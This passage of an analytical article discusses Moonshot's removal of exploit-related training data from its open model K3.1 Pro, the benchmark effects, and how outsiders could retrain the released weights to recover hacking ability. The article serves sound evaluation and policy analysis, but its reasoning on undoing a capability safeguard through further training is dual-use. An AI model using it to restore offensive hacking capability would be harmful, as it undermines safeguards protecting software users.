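The removal doubled the share of exploit tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as K3. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the removal put K3.1 Pro below a rival open model it had beaten. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. The company also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

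A 9.5-point reduction is a weak safeguard against an open model becoming a hacking agent. General coding training had already taught the model most of what the test required. For a much larger reduction, Moonshot would probably have to cut general coding tasks as well, which would make the model worse at the work most of its users want.

Anyone with enough computing power can also train the released weights further. Moonshot hasn't reported how much security training it would take to regain the lost points, so it is unclear whether the removal would delay a capable group by days or by months.

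Defenders also lose some of this ability, which they use to check whether a reported flaw is real and how urgent it is. Moonshot itself argues that open models help people audit old code that rarely gets a security review. It gave no figures for how the removal affected repair work, so the harm to those users is unknown.

Testing the released model shows evaluators only what it can do today, but they also need to know what it could do after someone retrains it. Only Moonshot has the version trained without the removal, so outsiders would have to retrain the public one and test it again. That takes a good supply of security tasks with sound graders, which evaluators would find harder to get if researchers stopped publishing them and vendors had to vet every buyer.
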